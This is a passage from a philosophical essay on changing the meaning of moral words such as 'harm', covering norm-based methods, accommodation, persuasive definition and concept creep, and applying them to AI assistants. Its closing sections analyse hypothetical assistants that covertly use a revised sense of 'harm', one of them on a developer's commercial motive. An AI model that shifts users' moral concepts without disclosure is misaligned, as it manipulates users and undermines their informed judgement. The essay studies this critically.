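Rorty's own starting point gives this reply some support. Brandom's *Vocabularies of Pragmatism* traces Rorty's talk of vocabularies to W. V. Quine, who attacked the idea that people first fix what their words mean and then separately form beliefs with them. If Quine was right, there is no sharp line between changing what one means by "harm" and changing one's mind about harm. People often change their minds for reasons, so unless Rorty can show that meanings pose a special obstacle, people should be able to make small changes of meaning for reasons too.

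Rorty's defenders have also found a larger role for reasons in his work than the 1989 book suggests. On Voparil's (2026) reading, Rorty prizes new vocabularies but still lets people judge some better than others by standards internal to their practices. Penelas (2026), in *Ramberg on Rorty's final vocabularies*, recalls that in 2000 Rorty conceded to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg that his own view could accommodate the idea of "getting things right". Both points make it less likely that Rorty would have wanted to treat an argument about one word like a mass conversion, though neither provides a common standard for judging between rival vocabularies.

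The reply fails when people disagree about the very aims and words that were supposed to be common ground. Someone may believe that the worst thing one person can do to another is to lead them into sin, and that distress which turns a sinner back is a blessing. This person may not accept that serious distress makes a life worse, and may mean something different by a life going well. A reformer can look for further common ground, but if there is none, Queloz's three-line argument can't help, because it gives reasons only to those who share the concern. People's concerns also depend partly on their concepts. Queloz himself says that vague wishes often become definite concerns only when other people press us to declare what we want, and some of that pressure comes in the form of words.

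It can also fail bit by bit. Suppose that someone changes "harm", then "violence", then "safety" and then "respect", relying at each step on the words already changed. Each step changes only one word, but by the end the listener may have a new moral vocabulary and be unable to state the old objections in the way that once made them seem strong. If the reformer declared and defended each step, the listener can at least go back over them. Otherwise, the result is close to what Rorty described. This matters for AI assistants because training can shift their use of many moral words at once. An assistant changed in this way is more like a person with a new vocabulary than a campaigner with a proposal about "harm".

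### Convincing a few and letting others follow

A reformer may be able to persuade a seminar through direct argument, but hardly anyone has time to discuss the meaning of "harm" with a whole country. The philosopher Christian Nimtz has proposed a way to reach everyone else that still relies on convincing people. He takes it from the work of Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms and how to change them.

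In Bicchieri's technical sense, a rule is a social norm in a community if most people there follow it because they believe that most of their reference network follows it and that most of the network thinks one ought to. A person's reference network is the people they look to in such matters. Villagers may keep up an inconvenient hygiene routine, for example, because their leaders do and insist that everybody should. Someone who would wash their hands whatever the neighbours did is following what Bicchieri calls a moral norm. A few people with such conviction can sustain a practice across a community if the others look to them.

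Nimtz applies this to words. Suppose reformers want hospital staff to count severe distress as harm when they report incidents. On Nimtz's template, they would first find a group that already leans towards this usage and whose lead the other staff follow, or could be convinced to follow. Experienced ward nurses might be such a group. Second, the reformers would convince the nurses, perhaps with an argument like the one above, that staff ought to report distress as harm, and rely on this conviction to get the nurses to do so. Third, they would convince the other staff to take the nurses as their guide on this question, and tell them what the nurses do and think others should do. Finally, they would convince the other staff that the nurses have good reasons for their view.

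The porters and surgeons only have to accept that the nurses aren't being silly in counting distress as harm, not that the nurses are right. Nimtz calls this motive oblique motivation, in which people follow a rule they aren't convinced of because those they look to seem to have legitimate reasons for thinking they should. The surgeons may think that nurses know more about patients' distress, find the nurses' arguments respectable but not quite persuasive, or have no strong view and see no harm in going along. Nimtz expects this method to work on a larger scale than direct argument because it is easier to convince people that someone else's view is legitimate than that it is right.

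This may still be rational persuasion, since following someone else's judgement can be entirely reasonable, as when patients take a prescribed drug without reading the trials. The surgeons can assess and reject their reasons for trusting the nurses, but they have not assessed any reasons for counting distress as harm. If the nurses are wrong about distress, the surgeons will be wrong too, and won't be in a good position to find out. Nimtz admits that people who go along in this way may be less than ideally rational, particularly if they were competent to make up their own minds and never bothered. He also admits that in practice some will comply out of bias or fear of standing out. Kitsik considers Nimtz's approach paternalistic, but Nimtz rejects the charge, arguing that every step works by convincing somebody.

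Nimtz concedes that the method won't work for a word like "liberal", whose meaning divides political camps, because there is no group that both camps would look to. The moral word "fair" often has the same problem. Bank managers and civil rights campaigners, for example, may trust different people on the subject.

### The dark template

Bicchieri's norms can work without good reasons. People may look to a group because others pressure them to, and follow its rules because they expect punishment if they don't. Nimtz therefore describes a second procedure, which he calls the "dark template". A group of like-minded people agree that everyone should use a word their way, appoint themselves the authority on it, and come to treat any other usage as an intolerable offence. They present themselves to the public as the proper authority, and make it known that anyone who uses the word differently,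 or looks elsewhere for guidance, risks a campaign of public degradation.

The dark template can start among ordinary people, without a government ministry. Nimtz suspects that it often works better than the honest one, but he thinks it violates liberal and democratic standards because anybody could use it to coerce others into almost any usage, good or bad.

Queloz's account of reasons can't by itself distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Someone who faces public disgrace for saying "he upset her, but he didn't harm her" has a good reason to stop saying it, since everyone wants to avoid disgrace. Queloz discusses a similar case in which a gay man in a violently homophobic society stays safer by going along with the concept of a "real man". The man has some reason to heed the concept but much stronger reasons not to embrace it. The dark template seems wrong because the reformers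 themselves create the danger that the new usage protects people from. Such a reason doesn't support the concept itself, since the same threat would have worked for the opposite concept.

In practice the two procedures may be hard to distinguish. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense includes the belief that others think one ought to comply, and people who think others ought to comply usually disapprove of those who don't. If the nurses roll their eyes at a surgeon who leaves distress out of a report, the surgeon may change the report because of their disapproval rather than out of respect for their reasons. Flanigan and Davis's worry about shaming applies here, even if the reformers never intended to shame anyone. A rough test is whether people would keep to the new usage if they could return to the old one without penalty.

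### Did Queloz and Bieber look only at ministries?

Nimtz uses his template to object to Queloz and Bieber's argument against making concept change easy. They describe a tension between liberal democracy and the very ambition to overcome the difficulty of getting people to use a concept. He says they examine only one method, giving an institution top-down control, which he accepts is dangerous. His own method has no central office and no enforcement, so he thinks they can't draw conclusions about implementation in general from the dangers of top-down control. The contrast between his two templates shows that the risks depend on the procedure.

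The objection is right about the general claim. The case against a ministry does not show that it would be bad for people to become better at convincing each other, though some of the paper's more sweeping sentences could be read as implying that it would. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nimtz's template requires persuasion at every step, as Queloz and Bieber ask. Reformers who must first convince the nurses, and may fail, have no power to enforce anything. Nimtz has in effect described a method of the kind Queloz and Bieber would permit, and has also shown, with the dark template, that doing without a ministry isn't enough.

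Their fear still applies to his honest template when a whole community takes its moral words from one small group. Nimtz allows for reference networks of different shapes. In some, most people look to a neighbour, who looks to another neighbour, and influence is spread across the community, while in others nearly everyone looks to the same few people. Nimtz also notes that people don't always choose whom they look to, since social and economic circumstances may determine it. Anyone who takes over a small group that the whole community looks to acquires a great deal of influence over its moral words, and the followers may go on trusting the group for some time after it has stopped deserving their trust. The reformers have coerced nobody, but Shklar's worry about power in the wrong hands seems just as relevant, so the shape of the network matters as well as the honesty of the procedure.

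### Whom to follow on a moral word

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. Experimenters have since used the word to study how people take up a revised concept. Most people who now say there are eight planets have never read the definition. Deference means using a word as others do because you think they know or decide its proper use. It is reasonable here because astronomers know far more than the rest of us about what orbits the sun, and they need the word more, for purposes most people are happy to leave to them. Outsiders can also check some of their competence, since eclipses occur when astronomers say they will, and the answer matters little to anyone else. Even so, the vote was a decision about how to classify things, not a discovery, and some planetary scientists still reject it.

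With "harm", some of these conditions may hold without the others. Psychologists may know better than others how long humiliation lasts or what it does to people, lexicographers know how people use the word "harm", and philosophers are practised at spotting bad arguments. But there is no equivalent of the eclipse to show that one person judges what matters better than another, so people mostly have to rely on their existing moral views to pick out a moral expert. Some philosophers think that moral experts exist and are only hard to recognise, but that leaves much the same problem for someone deciding whom to follow.

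Queloz's account suggests that deference may be reasonable on parts of the question. In the argument for the wide sense of "harm", a listener could sensibly take a psychologist's word that people overlook distress when they don't classify it as harm, if good studies supported the claim. A thoughtful friend might help the listener judge whether distress that doesn't affect a person's interests makes their life worse, but the psychologist has no special authority on that question. Only the listener can settle what they want the concept for and how much weight to give to the liberty that a wider concept might endanger. A friend might know the listener well enough to point out a concern they had forgotten, but the listener would still have to endorse it.

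Pollock (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering and Semantic Deference*, argues that when a reform has a moral aim such as social equality, success can require that people not defer to others about the aspects of the concept that matter. For example, someone might call two men "married" only because the law now does, as they might call a tomato a fruit. They use the word correctly but may still think of the couple exactly as before, in which case a campaign to have people see these couples as equals hasn't yet succeeded with them. Reformers who want people to take distress more seriously have the same reason to want people to understand the revised concept, but deference is enough for a hospital that only needs consistent incident reports.

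An AI assistant can summarise how people use "harm", report what psychologists have found about humiliation and set out the arguments on both sides, often better than most people the user could ask. This is a good reason to consult it on the factual parts of the question, but not to adopt whatever sense of "harm" it happens to use.

To follow an assistant's usage out of oblique motivation, a user would have to believe that somebody has good reasons for it. If the company chose the wide sense after careful thought, those reasons exist, and the user could judge them if the company published them. If the assistant picked up the wide sense from its training text and nobody considered the matter, there may be nobody whose reasons the user could trust. The assistant might give a good argument for the wide sense if asked, but then the user should judge the argument on its merits, and the assistant's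 habit of using the word that way doesn't strengthen it.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from assistants. When reformers convince forty nurses one by one, each nurse has a chance to notice a flaw in the argument, so their agreement is some evidence that the argument is sound. If forty users ask the same assistant whether a cruel joke harmed somebody and get the same answer, they have consulted one source forty times. Assistants from different companies are somewhat more independent, but companies train them on much of the same text. A user may also take an assistant's consistent usage as a sign of how most people speak. That belief may be false, but it is one of the two beliefs that sustain a social norm.

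An assistant would therefore be worth following on "harm", to a limited extent, if the people responsible for it had reasons for their choice of sense and published them, if people independent of the company had examined those reasons, and if users could easily get the same help in the other sense. These conditions are demanding, but they are roughly what Nimtz's template requires of a human group, since his reformers have to tell people whom they are following and convince them that those people have good reasons. An assistant that revises the concept without saying so does neither. Its users may pick up the new sense, but they can't defer to anyone's judgement about it if they don't know there was anything to judge.

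### Why people have reasons to refuse

Gibbons (2022) argues in *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* that people who resist adopting a better concept are often rational to do so, given what they want. Reformers sometimes write as though only ignorance or habit held these people back.

Some of them have money at stake. Mississippi passed a law to stop makers of plant-based food from calling their products "veggie burgers" or "vegan hot dogs". Its supporters said they were protecting shoppers from confusion, while the makers said the real aim was to protect farmers from competition. Both sides had an obvious financial interest in what "burger" covers. Power can also give people an interest in how a word is defined. Officials who want to waterboard prisoners have a reason to want a definition of torture that excludes waterboarding.

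Others resist because doing so raises their standing. Gibbons calls this conceptual grandstanding and gives the example of Jack, who says he is a socialist and wants policies like Scandinavia's. Jill replies that Scandinavian countries aren't socialist. Jack explains that those policies are all he means by the word, so they could drop it and discuss the policies. But Jill has an audience of political allies, so she says that real socialism requires central planning. She gains their approval by rejecting Jack's use of the word, even if her own definition isn't useful and she doesn't win the argument.

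Some people resist because they think the reform is wrong. This is probably the most important motive for resisting changes to "harm" and "fair", and Gibbons expects it to get stronger as the stakes rise, which would make the most valuable reforms the hardest to carry out. He doubts that objective moral facts would help, if there are any. Even if one side were right about them, the other would keep disagreeing, as people do about other matters.

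Gibbons recommends that reformers try to change people's incentives before, or along with, their concepts. His most detailed proposals are for academic philosophy, where he thinks people can advance their careers by taking bold positions against one another. Journals and conferences could give similar rewards for work that settles old disputes about concepts. He concedes that similar changes would be much harder to make for the general public, and that some conflict is useful.

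Such measures differ a good deal in how compatible they are with rational persuasion. If Jill's allies stopped punishing each other for conceding a point, she would be freer to consider what Jack means, and her decision would depend more on his reasons. If a foundation paid people to use "socialism" in Jack's sense, she might well switch for the money. The payment would be gentler than the threats in Nimtz's dark template, but just as irrelevant to whether Jack's concept is a good one. Reformers who want to persuade can remove the penalties for changing one's mind, but they are no longer persuading when they reward people for one answer.

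Queloz and Bieber would also see a benefit in this resistance. People who refuse a new sense of "fair" out of self-interest, or to impress their friends, still make it harder for any one party to impose its own sense of the word. They force the reformers to explain themselves in public, where people with no stake in the matter can listen.

Much of this resistance depends on people noticing that someone is trying to change a word's meaning, and some of it depends on having an audience. A user who asks an assistant about a friend's novel has no allies to impress and no Jack to argue with. If the assistant uses "harm" in the wide sense without saying so, a user who would have fought the revision in a public debate may read the answer and move on.

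## How repeated use changes what a word means to people

People can pick up a new sense of a word without hearing an argument for it or deciding to trust anyone. They learned most of their vocabulary by listening to others, and they keep adjusting it all their lives. A reformer can therefore use "harm" as if it already had the wide sense and leave listeners to infer that sense from how the word is used.

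### How a listener adjusts

The American philosopher David Lewis described the first step in 1979, in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game". He compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines which moves are acceptable. The score of a conversation includes what everyone takes for granted and how strictly they are using their words. It tends to change so that what someone has just said becomes acceptable, provided nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. Baseball doesn't work this way, because when a batter walks to first base after only three balls, the count doesn't change to make the walk correct. But if a colleague says "my sister is picking me up", people who had never heard of a sister start taking her existence for granted.

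Suppose the colleague says that a blunt review harmed a novelist. A listener who knows that the novelist cried for an evening, but that her career and health are fine, can object or can go along with the remark by taking "harm" to include an evening's tears. A listener who knows nothing about the novelist will probably assume that the review damaged her career, and so won't learn how the colleague uses "harm". A reformer who relies on usage alone will therefore teach the new sense mostly to people who know the facts of each case, and will mislead many of the others.

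Lewis also thought that standards rise more easily than they fall. If someone points out tiny bumps in a desk and says it isn't really flat, others tend to go along, and it then sounds odd to insist that the desk is flat. "Harmless" may work the same way, though Lewis didn't discuss that word. Once someone has mentioned that a joke upset a guest, it becomes awkward to keep calling the joke harmless. If the analogy holds, accommodation favors the wide sense of "harm" over the interest sense, regardless of which is better.

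Some people's remarks change the score more than others'. In one of Lewis's examples, whatever a master tells a slave is permissible becomes permissible, while the slave's remarks have no such effect.

### From adjustment to habit

Going along with a colleague's use of a word during one conversation doesn't yet change the listener's own concept. Some philosophers, including Edouard Machery, take a concept to be the information a person retrieves automatically, as Isern-Mas (2023) explains in *Implementing Conceptual Engineering*. On this view, the listener's concept of harm has changed once thinking about harm automatically brings distress to mind.

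Once repeated use has changed what a word means to someone, the new meaning affects what they notice and infer. For example, a person may come to count being upset as harm. When they read that a round of layoffs "harmed nobody," they will wonder whether anyone was upset. When they hear that a joke "harmed" a guest, they will expect an apology without asking what happened to the guest.

The philosopher Eugen Fischer has used experiments from the psychology of language to study why this takes so long. When a word has several senses, hearing it tends to activate the most familiar one and the inferences that usually go with it, even if the context shows that the speaker means something else. Listeners who know that a colleague calls mere distress "harm" may therefore still half-expect lasting damage. Repetition should weaken this effect as the new sense becomes as familiar as the old one. Until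 then, a speaker who uses the wide sense provokes some of the alarm that belongs to the interest sense.

Machery doubts that repetition always works. He thinks that some of our most used concepts are "attractors", meaning that people keep returning to the old content whatever reformers do. Nobody has shown whether "harm" is one of these. Kapatsinski (2023), by contrast, argues in *Lexical frequency and diffusion* that speakers extend frequent words to new uses more readily because they come to mind more easily. "Harm" and "fair" are both common words. Both views may be right, since a speaker who readily stretches a word may still have listeners who fall back on its old sense.

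According to Isern-Mas, Steffen Koch thinks that reformers who reach enough people and remain consistent will eventually change a word's public meaning as well as what speakers mean by it. Max Deutsch replies that they will only have changed what speakers mean.

### Keeping the force of a word

A persuasive definition changes what a word covers while keeping its emotional force. The term comes from a 1938 paper by Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who thought that moral language largely expresses and influences attitudes.

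Charles Stevenson imagined a community that used "culture" to mean wide reading and acquaintance with the arts. People admired these things, so the word gradually became a term of praise. Then someone who cared more about imagination announced that the real meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. Listeners who accepted this began to admire imaginative people more and well-read people less, though the speaker had told them nothing new about either group. The redefinition worked because a word usually keeps its emotional force when what it describes changes.

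Political consultants often attach a new feeling to something by changing the word for it. Frank Luntz, for example, encouraged American politicians to say "death tax" instead of "estate tax".

Stevenson didn't think people could avoid this kind of persuasion altogether. They have to decide which of it to accept, and an explicit definition helps them decide. He noticed that persuasive definitions often include "real" or "true", which are useful warning signs. If someone says that real harm is any suffering, a listener can dispute that definition. But a speaker who just calls an upsetting joke harmful gives listeners no definition to dispute, and most will only think about whether the joke was upsetting.

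### Sterken's defence of speaking as if

In a chapter of Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's collection *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), the philosopher of language Rachel Sterken defends using a word as if it already had the meaning the speaker wants it to have. She is especially interested in cases where the listener isn't fully aware that the speaker is doing this.

Sterken's main example uses Sally Haslanger's proposal that a woman is, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features it takes to be female. Amanda, who accepts the proposal, tells her friend Beau, "We need to get rid of women." She means that nobody should be subordinated in this way, but Beau thinks she wants to get rid of half of humanity. Sterken thinks Beau's horror can be useful because it may make Beau stop and ask what Amanda means, think about the word, and come to see why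 she wants to change it. Sterken calls this a transformative communicative disruption.

A reformer can also disrupt a conversation by deliberately misunderstanding other people. For example, when a father says he hopes his small daughter will grow up to be a strong and powerful woman, the reformer asks why he wants her to be unjustly subordinated.

Sterken recognises that this can do a good deal of damage. The philosopher Jennifer Saul had already objected that Amanda and Beau will misunderstand each other. Sterken adds that the misunderstanding can spread, because a friend who trusts Amanda may repeat her words to people who have never heard of Haslanger's proposal. Amanda also comes close to lying. She knows what her sentence means in English and believes it is false in that sense, so whether she is lying depends on whether she intends Beau to believe it. Sterken argues that the plan depends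 on something like this intention, since Beau has to get the wrong idea before it can shock him into thinking.

Sterken answers that Amanda intends Beau to look back on the conversation one day and understand what she meant. Sterken compares this to the white lies that teachers tell about a difficult subject until their pupils can follow the full story. She requires the reformer to have good reason to believe that the project has a fair chance of success and won't seriously damage the language people rely on to communicate. Even so, she admits that the strategy is risky and may mislead people for a long time.

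The defence works best when the sentence is shocking. But "That review will harm her" shocks nobody, because listeners can easily understand "harm" in the interest sense. They have no reason to stop and think, and may never reach the understanding that is supposed to justify the earlier confusion. The comparison with teachers has the same weakness, since teachers expect someone to correct the white lie later.

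Another of Sterken's examples seems much easier to defend. Some babies wear clothes printed with "I love my mommies!", which presupposes that a child can have two mothers. Readers who had never thought about this can work out what the phrase means without having to believe anything false. They adjust as Lewis described, and the relevant fact is not hidden from them. The example suggests that speaking as if a word had a new sense can be acceptable when listeners can recover that sense from what they see and hear, but it gives less support to misleading them first.

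### Arguing about a word by using it

Two people are making chili. One tastes it and says, "That is spicy." The other tastes it and says that it isn't. They may agree about how the chili tastes and how many peppers are in it, and disagree only about what should count as "spicy" while they cook. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, who discussed the example in 2013, call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each cook uses the word "spicy" in the way they favor, without talking about the word itself.

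Plunkett and Sundell think that many moral and political disputes work like this. Two people who know exactly what interrogators do when they waterboard a prisoner may still argue about whether it is torture. Even if each means something different by "torture", the disagreement is real and worth having, because a great deal depends on what people agree to call torture. Sterken distinguishes negotiations like the one about the chili, where the cooks only need a standard for tonight's dinner, from the efforts of a reformer such as Amanda, who wants everybody to permanently change how they use a word.

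Neither cook has given an argument or announced a change in meaning, and they may not realise that they are disagreeing about a word. Yet the exchange seems fair. Both have tasted the chili, so neither can present a new standard for the word as a fact about the dish. Each can see what depends on the outcome and can reject the other's usage by keeping their own, at the risk of some teasing at most. Refusing also has an effect, because a cook who wants to add more peppers then has to persuade the other, give way or compromise, and either of them may end up using the word differently.

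These conditions can fail even in a kitchen. If one cook employs the other, the employer's "that's not spicy" may settle the matter, just as the master's word settles what is permissible. The conditions fail more easily with moral words, because the facts are often less obvious than the taste of chili.

Answering back can make up for some of this. If one bank employee calls the lending policy unfair, another can reply that everybody who would repay gets a loan. The first will probably answer that group B still gets half as many loans. After one objection, they have discovered that they mean different things by "fair" and have started exchanging reasons. But this exchange is a negotiation only if each speaker's usage depends at least a little on what the other says. Someone who would keep using "fair" the same way whatever the reply is only waiting for the others to give in.

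### A toy model of repeated use

When people hear a word used in a new sense, they also learn something about how others talk. Learning this way is sensible, since they need to know what their neighbours mean. The following model, which uses invented numbers, shows how it can go wrong.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that people in her community now use "harm" in the wide sense. She then comes across several borderline uses, in which someone calls mere distress "harm". Each use is twice as likely if the community has adopted the wide sense as it is if it hasn't.

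She should apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, by starting with odds of 1 to 9 and doubling them for each independent use. Five uses multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, giving 32 to 9, or a probability of 32/41, about 78%.

But if all five uses come from one AI assistant whose training has settled how it uses "harm", they count as a single observation. After the first use, the other four would follow however the user's community speaks, so they give her no further evidence. The odds double only once, to 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 2/11, about 18%.

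| Borderline uses | Credence if the uses are independent | Credence if one policy produces them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 64% | 18% |
| 5 | 78% | 18% |

A user who ends up at 78% has reasoned correctly from the assumption that the uses were independent, but that assumption is false. It would have been roughly true of five neighbours, although neighbours copy one another and read the same news, so they count as somewhat fewer than five independent sources. The newspapers and broadcasts that Klemperer followed were a more extreme case, because they all followed a single policy.

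Even 18% may be too high. That figure depends on the company being twice as likely to choose the wide sense when the community uses it as when it doesn't. If the company chose that sense purely for its own reasons, such as caution about upsetting people, even the first use is no evidence about the community, and the user should stay at 10%.

If many users wrongly conclude that the wide sense of "harm" is now normal and start using it, their belief will become true. Their friends will hear the wide sense from several people and treat those people as independent sources, although they all picked it up from the same assistant. Perhaps nobody will have considered whether people should use the word that way.

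The model covers only what a person believes about other people's usage. She might be 78% sure that everyone else calls distress "harm" and still refuse to do so herself. People also don't calculate like this, and no one knows whether the right figure for a borderline use of "harm" is anywhere near two. But the model shows that even a careful listener can draw the wrong conclusion from repetition, because the mistake comes from what she doesn't know about the source.

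### Change that nobody planned

Words like "harm" also change when nobody is trying to change them. In 2016 Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, published a paper on what he called concept creep. He argued that psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had expanded over several decades to cover both new kinds of case and milder ones. For example, "bullying" once referred mainly to what children did to each other at school, but researchers now also apply it to adults at work. Haslam told the *New Statesman* that he hadn't expected the paper to have much impact, even within psychology (McBain, 2022, *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*).

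Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam later tested the idea on a large collection of psychology abstracts published between 1980 and 2019. They used two statistical models that infer a word's meaning from the words around it to study "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma". Several of these concepts showed signs of broadening. This is good evidence that psychologists' usage changed, but weaker evidence about everyone else's, and it doesn't show what caused the change.

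One possible cause is that the serious cases became rarer. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments that tested this, with 342 Harvard students in the final data. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, but for the others that share fell after the first 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. The students who saw fewer blue dots over time began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other group's answers hardly changed.

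The effect was difficult to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots dropped all at once. In another experiment, they asked some participants to answer consistently and offered others a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted, though the group offered the bonus shifted less than the group given only the instruction. When blue dots became more common instead, people's concept of blue shrank.

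Levari and colleagues then tested judgements closer to moral ones. In an experiment with 48 participants, people started to see more neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for research on human volunteers. One proposal that earlier raters had found ambiguous was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while students who saw a steady mix did not.

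Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the color experiment in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* and found that the result depends on whether people learn the right answer. They analysed data from 51 online participants and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people's concept of blue expanded as before. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, the concept contracted. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, produced a similar pattern, except that people who started with feedback showed no expansion when they then did the task without it. There is no agreed set of right answers for "harm", so the version without feedback is probably the better comparison, although friends who object may provide a little feedback.

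The evidence is more mixed outside the laboratory experiments with colored dots. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites studies in which seeing more thin bodies changed women's judgements of women's body size, while men's judgements of men did not change in the same way. Clearer Thinking, a group that reruns published psychology experiments, failed to replicate the result for women with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original. The group doesn't consider this strong evidence against the effect, because the experiment rarely showed the mid-sized bodies on which judgements were most likely to shift. A researcher commenting in March 2026 on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks volunteers for replications, reports reproducing the first color experiment but says a student's online replication failed. *The effect of stimulus frequency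 and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colors.

It is also unclear whether the participants' concepts really changed. The leading explanation is that people judge each case by its place among the others they have recently seen. On this view, people call a dot blue much as they might call a dish spicy after a week of bland food. In a later study, Levari reduced or removed the effect by extending the range of examples so that the ambiguous ones kept their relative position. Albrecht and Spektor note that it is unknown whether the shift lasts when the surroundings change. A shift in judgment during an hour of looking at dots is also very different from forty years of change in what psychologists call trauma.

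Still, the experiments make it harder to tell what has changed a person's concept. If people who talk to an AI assistant every day gradually count more things as harm, the cause may be how the assistant uses the word, how people around them use it, or a decline in the serious harms they come across. To tell the causes apart, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who hadn't used the assistant, or who had used one that kept to the narrower sense.

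## When an AI assistant's revised use of "harm" is manipulation

An assistant that counts distress as harm will tell a user that a blunt review would harm a novelist friend, even if she would only cry for an evening. Whether this is manipulation may depend on how the assistant came to use the word that way, and four versions of it need separate treatment:

- Version A tells users that it counts distress as harm, explains why, and switches to the other sense if they prefer.
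- Version B uses the wide sense without saying so, because its developer thinks that sense is correct.
- Version C also uses it without saying so. Its developer privately thinks that mere distress isn't harm, but it sells software that screens workplace messages and wants people to condemn more of what their colleagues write.
- Version D picked up the wide sense in training. Nobody at the company chose it or has noticed it.

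B, C and D give the same answer, word for word, so if only C manipulates the user, that must be because of what C's developer wanted.

### Does the answer bypass the user's reason?

The assistant's user reasons well, but from a false belief. They take the answer to mean that the friend's career will suffer, weigh this against the value of honest criticism, and decide to soften the review. People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) are hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising, all imagined as working much better than they probably do. If manipulation has to bypass reason this completely, then the user isn't manipulated, but neither are the victims of guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, who also deliberate.

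On a looser reading, any non-rational influence bypasses reason, but bypassing reason in this sense can't be enough to make an influence manipulative. People who dress up for a job interview influence the interviewer non-rationally, and few would call that manipulation. Children also learn the word "harm" from their parents without weighing reasons for using it one way or another. B, C and D bypass reason in one respect, since after hundreds of answers the user may count distress as harm without ever having considered whether to, but this alone doesn't make them manipulative.

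Massimo Renzo, whose 2025 work the entry discusses, thinks manipulators exploit a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it, by interfering so that the person's efforts to respond to reasons go wrong. This describes the softened review better than bypassing does. But Renzo requires the interference to be intentional, which rules out D.

### What the developer was trying to do

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to levers inside a person, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting. Suppose Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic and Mary has to cancel. Paul knows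 that regret would be the fitting response, but he dislikes Mary, so he tries to make Peter angry with her, which he can do without lying.

The word "harm" can move two of the levers. It may give the user a false belief about the friend's career, and it may alarm the user as if that career were ruined when the friend only had a bad evening. Noggle mentions loaded language as one way of leading people astray without lying.

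But people disagree about how much alarm a friend's tears deserve, so the theory has to specify whose standard counts. Noggle chooses the influencer's, by analogy with lying. Someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. Similarly, people who try to move you towards beliefs and feelings they think are right aren't manipulating you, even if their advice is terrible.

B's developer seems sincere in this way, since it believes that an evening's tears are harm and that users should treat them as such. Gillian Brock raised a similar case as an objection to Noggle, an advertiser who uses non-rational methods but sincerely believes in the message. Noggle answered that because the advertiser is sincere, this is not manipulation, though it may still be wrong.

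The answer doesn't settle B, because the developer may know that many users will take "harm" as a warning about the friend's career, which it believes is false. The developer isn't trying to mislead anybody if this misunderstanding is only a side effect. But if the developer relies on the misunderstanding to make users take distress seriously, it is trying to give them a belief it considers false. On Noggle's theory, that is manipulation whatever the developer thinks about distress.

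C is a clear case of manipulation, since the developer wants users to judge remarks in a way it considers mistaken. D isn't manipulative on this theory because nobody is trying to influence the user's beliefs or feelings. Noggle accepts results like this. He thinks there is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it, and influencers can at least know their own intentions. He admits that others will often find these intentions hard to discover, and thinks we are best placed to judge our friends and family. A company's users are very badly placed, since they would probably need to read its internal messages to find out whether they have B or C.

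In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Ways to influence people covertly include deceiving them and exploiting their mental shortcuts. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, whereas a nutrition label only gives them more to think about.

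The assistant's influence is better hidden when it changes a user's concept of harm over many conversations than when it affects a single decision. Users who wonder why they softened a review will remember the assistant's answer, but not that it used "harm" in an unexpected sense. They could quickly ask what the assistant meant, but people who don't suspect a second sense have no reason to ask. A user who has come to count every upset as harm after a year of such answers would find the cause much harder to trace.

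The definition also requires the influencer to exploit a weakness. Taking a word in its familiar sense is normally a sensible habit, and people could hardly talk to each other without it, but others can exploit it, as C's developer does. B's developer may never have thought about concealment and may just be using a word in what it thinks is the proper way. So C fits the definition, B probably doesn't, and D doesn't because it involves no intention.

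### Not caring whether people see a reason

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that people often manipulate one another openly. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. He makes her feel so guilty that she cancels the trip, and he doesn't need to hide anything to do it.

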